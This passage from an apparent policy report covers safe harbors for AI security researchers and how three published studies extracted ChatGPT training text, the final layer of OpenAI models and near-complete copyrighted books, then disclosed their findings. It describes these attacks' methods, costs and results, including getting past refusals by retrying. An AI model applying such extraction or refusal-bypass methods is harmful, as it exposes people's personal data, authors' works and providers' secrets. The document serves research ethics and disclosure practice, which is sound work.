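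The condition on money could decide whether the exemption covers professional bounty hunters. Infosecurity Magazine says researchers must not act for economic advantage, but HackerOne describes the forbidden motive as "improper financial gain", which would allow them to accept an advertised reward. Researchers must also not violate protected personal data, so someone who deliberately extracted a stranger's letter from a model would probably lose the exemption, while Ana's invented contract would not be a problem.

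Belgium has had an exemption since 2023 for people who report flaws to its national cybersecurity centre, but Britain has only promised one. In December 2025, the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government would amend the Computer Misuse Act to give researchers a statutory defence, subject to safeguards, according to Computing's *Government to reform Computer Misuse Act*. In February 2026, an opposition spokesman was still asking a House of Commons committee to require a review of whether such a defence was needed, according to TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026).

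The government has since put reform of the Computer Misuse Act into its planned National Security Bill. The CyberUp Campaign welcomed this in *Campaign welcomes King’s Speech commitment to update the Computer Misuse Act*, but said the test was whether the bill would contain a clear and workable defence that covers vulnerability research. Jen Ellis, who advises the government on cyber policy, told The Record that the proposal was "much narrower" than researchers had hoped. Until Parliament passes a defence, British testers depend on the consent of the companies whose systems they test.

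American state legislatures have mostly focused on developers. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) examined ten bills on advanced AI and found no safe harbor for security research that uses AI. A Michigan bill would require large developers to plan for cyberattacks that a model conducts or assists. The bill would not impose requirements on researchers, but Disclose.io argues that such laws can still discourage them. For example, a developer that has to watch for AI-assisted attacks may block an agent like Ana's, which is probing a tenant boundary with the operator's permission.

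### Bad actors and company control

In reply to critics who worry that thieves will call themselves researchers, Longpre and colleagues say that a safe harbor's protection depends on what a person did, which a court can examine afterwards. A thief who keeps customer files, sells them or reports nothing has broken the rules and can't claim protection. A competitor who poses as a doctor to get a rival's system prompt, as OpenEvidence alleged one did, would also have difficulty claiming it unless the competitor reported what it found and had no plan to use it in its own product.

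That reply is convincing for legal safe harbors, because a lawsuit comes after the event. It is weaker for technical ones, because a company has to decide whether to block an account while the requests are still arriving. Exempting everyone who claims to be a researcher would give thieves more time. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling researchers from thieves is the main challenge. Having universities approve researchers in advance would help, since the company could trace misuse to the university that vouched for the account, but it would exclude independent testers. For them, a quick appeal after a suspension is probably the most a company can safely offer.

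Others object that voluntary safe harbors leave companies in charge, since each company chooses whether to adopt one, which products to include and when to close the programme. Companies with a lot to hide have less reason than others to join. HackerOne hopes that widespread adoption will make customers and researchers expect a safe harbor, and a standard text makes it easier to notice when a company has weakened the usual promise. But HackerOne also sells the programmes in which companies adopt its statement, so its optimism deserves some caution. Longpre and colleagues concede that even their plan for outside reviewers could fail if developers chose only friendly partners.

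A statutory safe harbor would take the decision about criminal liability away from companies, and Stanford HAI wants policymakers to prioritize one. But a law that covered only "security vulnerabilities" would leave the same gap as the Justice Department's policy, and an exemption from criminal law would not by itself stop a company from suing for breach of contract. Companies can already waive that claim by adding a few sentences to their terms.

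## How published studies proved and disclosed extraction

A safe harbor protects a researcher who reports a leak, but with a language model she may not know whether she has found one. Suppose a model prints a stranger's name, street and telephone number. The model may have memorised these details from a web page, or it may have made them up by imitating the many addresses in its training text. She could ring the number to check, but then she would be using a stranger's personal data, which testing rules generally forbid.

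Text that a model invents can look extracted, even to someone who has read the original. When Ahmed and colleagues tried to recover *A Game of Thrones* from GPT-4.1, the model wrote a scene with the novel's characters, monsters and much of its plot. They compared the scene with the book and counted no extracted words.

Researchers can compare the output with public text, plant a marker and check whether it appears in the output, or ask the provider to confirm what they found.

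### Comparison with public text

A long word-for-word match between a model's output and an existing document is good evidence that the model memorised the text. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2023) set the minimum match length at 50 tokens, or about 38 words. To choose that length, they compared recent news articles with older training text. They found no overlap longer than 25 tokens, apart from direct quotations, and doubled that figure to be safe.

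OpenAI keeps ChatGPT's training data secret, so Nasr and colleagues checked its outputs against a substitute they built from four public collections of text, about nine terabytes in all. A match shows that the passage already existed, and its length makes coincidence very unlikely. The absence of a match is much weaker evidence that a passage is new, because the substitute is incomplete. When they searched the web by hand for 494 outputs, they found 150, but only 70 matched the substitute.

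The same comparison let the researchers check whether personal data was real without contacting anyone. Of the outputs that seemed to contain personal details, 85.8% contained details that also appeared in the collection. The other 14.2% may have contained invented details, or real ones from pages the collection lacked.

Whole books need a different measure, because a model that reproduces a novel usually drops or changes some words. Ahmed and colleagues looked for stretches of output that matched the book and appeared in the same order. They joined stretches separated by at most two words and discarded any shorter than 20 words. Then they joined the rest across gaps of up to ten words and kept only those with at least 100 matching words. The share of the book extracted is *m*/*B*, where *m* is the number of matching words kept and *B* is the length of the book in words. By this measure,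 they extracted 4.0% of the first *Harry Potter* book from GPT-4.1, or about 3,200 words.

The researchers also tested the four models on a novel published on 31 July 2025, after developers had finished collecting the models' training data. None of the models could continue the novel's opening. If one had done so, the researchers would have had to doubt their other results.

Comparing output with the original text has two drawbacks. First, the researcher needs a copy of the original. Ahmed and colleagues took theirs from Books3, a collection that circulated through file sharing and contains books still in copyright. They say they keep it on a university computing cluster for research only. Second, the method can't prove a leak of a record that was never published, which is the kind that would worry a hospital most.

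### Planted markers

A planted marker solves both problems because the tester writes the secret herself, as Ana did with her invented contract containing a random string. But she could plant it only because she had a tenant to put it in, and none of the three studies below planted anything in a commercial model's training data.

Nasr and colleagues found that some of ChatGPT's output contained random identifiers, including an exact bitcoin address and web addresses with long random codes. These are nearly as useful as Ana's string, because even a short match is strong evidence. But the identifiers belonged to other people, and the researchers could not choose which ones came out.

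### Confirmation by the provider

Researchers cannot use public text to confirm that they have recovered part of a model's weights, so Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, tested their method on six open models whose internal sizes were known. For five of the models, their answer was within one of the published size. For GPT-2 Small, they measured 757 instead of 768, and further analysis showed that the model effectively used only 757 of its dimensions.

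The researchers then ran the method on OpenAI's closed models and asked OpenAI to check the answers, which it confirmed were right. A provider can quickly settle a question that outsiders might dispute for years, and nobody has to publish the secret. But readers have to trust a company with an interest in the result, and a less cooperative company could decline to answer.

### ChatGPT's training text in 2023

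Nasr and colleagues first tested ChatGPT, which ran GPT-3.5 at the time, with a method that had worked on older models. ChatGPT seemed to have memorised almost nothing, because only 0.02% of its output belonged to a copied 50-token passage. They then found an unusual kind of input that made it stop responding like a chatbot and produce text resembling ordinary web pages. For about $200 in queries, they recovered more than 10,000 different memorised passages. The longest, a website's terms of service, had over 4,000 characters.

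"Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models" checked 15,000 ChatGPT outputs for personal data and found memorised details in 16.9% of them. It also estimated that a bigger budget could yield about a gigabyte of training text. That estimate is much less certain than the count of passages actually extracted, because it assumes that ChatGPT would behave like a smaller open model over many more queries.

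Another of their tests shows why a refusal or a wrong answer is poor evidence that a model has not memorised a text. They took the 1,000 longest passages they had recovered and gave ChatGPT all but the last 50 tokens of each to complete. It completed only 3.5% of them exactly, while a sibling model with less training as a chatbot completed 75%. The usual test for memorisation would therefore have missed nearly all of the passages, although they were still in ChatGPT's weights.

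The researchers' account, *Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT*, gives the dates of the discovery and disclosure. Milad Nasr noticed the odd behaviour on 11 July 2023 while working on another paper. The team realised on 31 July that the output contained training text, sent OpenAI a draft on 30 August, and published on 28 November, 90 days later. The team also sent drafts to the makers of several open models in the study.

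The paper's ethics statement covers notice to developers but not advance permission or the deletion of recovered personal data. The team published the 100 longest passages, which lets others check the result. Terms of service and boilerplate are fairly safe to reprint, but personal contact details are less safe. The team recovered contact details for dozens of people, and the paper would have been a better model for later studies if it had clearly stated what happened to that data.

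OpenAI worked with the team to mitigate the flaw, but the fix may have been incomplete at first. Mondaq's *ChatGPT leaking data* reports that the results could still be reproduced in some cases that December. Its example is output about the conflict in the Middle East, but a model could easily compose new text on that subject, so confirming the claim would require a comparison like the one Nasr and colleagues made.

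### One layer of OpenAI's models in 2024

Carlini and colleagues set out to extract part of the model itself. Before a model picks its next token, it scores every token in its vocabulary. It computes the list of scores *z* from a shorter list of numbers, *x*, by the formula *z* = *Wx*. *W* is the model's last layer, a table of weights with one row for each token and one column for each number in *x*. The number of columns is the model's width, which roughly indicates its total size.

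In one open model, *x* has 8,192 numbers and *z* has 32,000, so every list of scores is a mixture of the same 8,192 columns. Similarly, points on a tilted sheet of paper have three coordinates each but all lie on a two-dimensional surface. Once someone has collected enough lists, each new one is a combination of earlier ones, and the number of independent lists equals the width. The same calculation yields the last layer multiplied by an unknown square table of numbers. Carlini and colleagues prove that, for models of the usual design, nobody can work out that table from the scores alone.

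Commercial services did not return complete lists of scores, but some offered functions that let the team work them out. The team recovered the whole last layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for $4 and $12. Finding the width of two versions of GPT-3.5 cost $200 and $800. The team estimated that extracting their last layers would cost $2,000 and $8,000, but did not do so, "to preserve security of the weights".

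OpenAI gave permission in advance. The study covered five of its models because the team could not get permission for any other commercial models. Afterwards, the researchers deleted all the data from the attack. They published the widths of three models that OpenAI had since retired, and withheld those of GPT-3.5 at OpenAI's request.

The companion post, *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), reports that the researchers built a working attack in November 2023 and notified the affected services in December. Google changed its service after a 90-day period, OpenAI followed on 3 March 2024, and the paper appeared that month. Both companies restricted requests that adjusted tokens' scores and also returned their probabilities, which made the attack more expensive but did not rule it out. Anthropic had never let customers adjust the scores, so its service was not vulnerable.

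Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta (2024) independently found much the same weakness and estimated the width of GPT-3.5 at about 4,096 in *Logits of API-Protected LLMs Leak Proprietary Information*. Their estimate was unconfirmed, but it meant that readers could soon make a good guess at the number Carlini and colleagues had confirmed and withheld.

Finlayson and colleagues also argued that this flaw has a benefit for customers. The scores can identify the model that produced them, so a customer could use them to detect an unannounced update or check which model a company is really serving. They suggested that providers might keep the functions for that reason. Removing them protects a provider's secrets but makes the provider harder to audit.

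Exposing scores remained risky after those changes. *What do your logits know?* (2026) reports that the few highest scores, like those real services return, can reveal attributes the user didn't ask about. Predictions of those attributes from the highest scores were better than chance but weaker than predictions made with full access to the scores.

### Thirteen books in 2025

Ahmed and colleagues ran their book experiments between mid-August and mid-September 2025, using eleven books in copyright and two in the public domain. They gave each model a short opening from a book, and any further text from that book had to come from the model.

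For the first *Harry Potter* book, the main stage of extraction cost as follows.

| Model | Share of the book extracted | Cost | Longest near-verbatim stretch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 95.8% | $119.97 | 6,658 words |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% | $2.44 | 9,070 words |
| Grok 3 | 70.3% | $8.16 | 6,337 words |
| GPT-4.1 | 4.0% | $1.37 | 821 words |

Claude also reproduced more than 94% of *1984*, *The Great Gatsby* and *Frankenstein*. The researchers could not get a usable start on *The Duchess War* from any model. Each figure comes from a single run, usually the most successful one, and settings varied between models. The figures show what was possible, but they are weak evidence of how often an ordinary user would see such text.

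A model may retain more of a book than a low extraction figure suggests. GPT-4.1 sometimes refused a request but complied with an identical one later. The researchers recovered more text when they started afresh at each chapter and retried after refusals.

On 9 September 2025, the researchers told Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI about the results and their plan to publish. All except xAI acknowledged the notice. By 29 November, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was no longer available in Anthropic's own chat interface, though the paper doesn't attribute this to the notice. When the 90-day disclosure period ended on 9 December, the procedure still worked on some of the systems. The paper came out in January 2026. It doesn't mention advance permission.

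The researchers released full comparisons for *Frankenstein* and *The Great Gatsby*, both in the public domain, so other people can check the measuring method on two complete books. For books in copyright, such as *Harry Potter*, they printed short excerpts and withheld the long outputs.

### The studies compared

| | Nasr and colleagues | Carlini and colleagues | Ahmed and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
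| Target | Training text in ChatGPT | Width and last layer of OpenAI models | Books memorised by four commercial models |
| Main proof | Matches with public text | OpenAI's confirmation | Matches with copies of the books |
| Advance permission | None mentioned in the ethics statement | Yes, from OpenAI | None mentioned |
| Recovered data | 100 longest passages published | Deleted | Two public-domain books published in full; only excerpts from the rest |
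| Notice to publication | 90 days | About three months | About four months |
| Was the information permitted? | Mostly, because it was already public; doubtful for personal data | No, apart from OpenAI's permission for the study | Yes to read, as published books; copyright still restricts copying |
| Was an access control bypassed? | No | No | No |

All three studies belong in the "no access control bypassed" column of the earlier two-by-two table. Nasr and colleagues got around ChatGPT's training as a chatbot. Carlini and colleagues used functions open to ordinary customers. Ahmed and colleagues got past refusals and some filters on copyrighted text, which applied regardless of who was asking. A court might still call such a filter a technical barrier, but these studies do not show that anyone can break into another customer's account.

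The studies differ in what they recovered. OpenAI was entitled to keep the width of GPT-3.5 secret, and its permission made the attempt to recover it clearly acceptable. A published novel is not secret, so the model developer's permission matters less, and the author and publisher have the most reason to object. Extracting personal details from ChatGPT is the hardest to justify, because OpenAI could not have consented on behalf of the people described.

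### Norms and goodwill

The 90-day wait comes closest to being a norm. All three teams used it, and Ahmed and colleagues cite as precedent Project Zero, a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software. The teams also notified every provider they knew to be affected, and Carlini and colleagues warned some unaffected providers in case a variation of the attack worked on their systems. Researchers can do all of this without a provider's consent. Ahmed and colleagues notified xAI and published their findings even though xAI did not respond.

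But three papers are a small sample, and they come from overlapping groups. Eight people worked on both the 2023 and 2024 studies, and one of them, A. Feder Cooper, also worked on the 2026 study. The papers may agree partly because these researchers share habits.

The 2024 team relied on OpenAI's goodwill for advance permission and confirmation, and was unusually well placed to get it, since one author worked at OpenAI and many of the others at Google DeepMind. An unknown researcher making the same request might have waited a long time for an answer. Permission also shaped the findings, because the team measured only models whose owner had agreed and left out a number that the owner wanted to keep private. Those terms were reasonable for a model's width, but would be bad if they let a company hide a leak of customers' data.

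Any researcher can delete what she recovered, but she can then no longer prove her result unless someone else has already confirmed it. Carlini and colleagues could delete everything because OpenAI had checked their numbers. Without such confirmation, a researcher could keep harmless examples, such as a public-domain book, and delete personal data after counting it.

The studies also recovered far more text than bug bounty rules normally allow. Under Microsoft's rule that testers stop after an initial proof, Nasr and colleagues would have had one passage and could not have estimated how many more ChatGPT had memorized. Measuring an extraction rate takes many examples, so researchers working under such rules need specific permission to do it.

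### Flaws with no complete fix

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher reports a flaw privately and gives the provider time to fix it before publishing. The practice developed for ordinary software, where an engineer can usually reproduce the fault, change the code and confirm the fix. Any of these steps can fail when the flaw allows extraction from a model.

*Extracting Training Data from ChatGPT* separates a vulnerability, the underlying weakness, from an exploit, a particular way of using it. OpenAI could block the input the team had found, for example with a filter, but ChatGPT would still have memorised the text, and a different input might extract it. Three months is plenty of time to block one exploit, but removing memorised text from a finished model is much harder.

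Google's figures for its first year of rewarding reports of flaws in generative AI suggest that such reports are still worth making. By October 2024 it had received more than 140 reports and paid out more than $50,000. About one in six reports, or roughly 23, led product teams to make a change. Within the limited scope Google had set, AI reports were about as likely to lead to a change as those in its wider bounty programme. The figures don't show how many of the changes removed the underlying weakness.

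Google sometimes had trouble reproducing a fault even when the report described it well and included a clear video. Closely related models can respond differently, and further training can make a fault disappear and later return. Google said it would look for ways to collect the technical details it needs without compromising users' privacy.

Because an attack can fail by chance, it is also hard to confirm that a repair worked, just as Ana couldn't certify the boundary between her tenants from failed attempts. A useful report therefore gives the number of attempts and successes, the date, the exact model version and the settings. Ahmed and colleagues recorded the versions and ran their tests within about a month because commercial systems change. Even with these details, nobody can repeat an experiment on a model that its developer has withdrawn.

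Google applies its usual disclosure policy to these flaws. It asks for reasonable notice and pays a reward only if it has had time to fix the problem, but it doesn't try to control what researchers disclose ("we buy bugs, not silence"). The condition is awkward when no complete fix exists, because a researcher who wants the reward needs to know whether a partial fix is enough or whether she could be waiting indefinitely.

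### Publication or further delay

Delaying publication is most justified when a provider can soon block the exploit and the model holds sensitive data. People whose telephone numbers are in a model's weights can do little to protect themselves, and a published method gives strangers a way to look for those numbers. Carlini and colleagues waited about three months to publish, until Google and OpenAI had changed their services in ways that made the attack more expensive.

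Keeping a flaw secret is less useful when other people are finding it too. In August 2023, while Nasr and colleagues were preparing their report to OpenAI, several independent researchers noticed the same odd behaviour in ChatGPT, and at least one posted about it publicly, though they hadn't realised that the output was training text. Finlayson and colleagues found the weakness in OpenAI's scores at about the same time as Carlini's team. Because the people involved were researchers, these cases don't show that criminals had found either flaw, but they make it hard to assume that nobody else would.

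Publication also helps people outside the company. Customers learn that they shouldn't rely on a model's refusals to protect confidential files they train it on. Courts get experimental results that they can consider as evidence. Ahmed and colleagues note that in two American copyright cases decided in 2025, the judges remarked that the authors who sued had not shown substantial copying in the models' output.

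Ahmed and colleagues were right to publish even though their procedure still worked on some systems. Publication helped thieves little, because they would be spending $120 on an imperfect copy of a novel that any bookshop sells. Waiting indefinitely would have let the providers decide when the public heard about the extraction. If the same procedure had recovered medical letters, the providers would have deserved more time, but only if they had a specific repair under way and a date for completing it. Without such a plan, the researchers could still have published the finding and withheld the letters and the working method.
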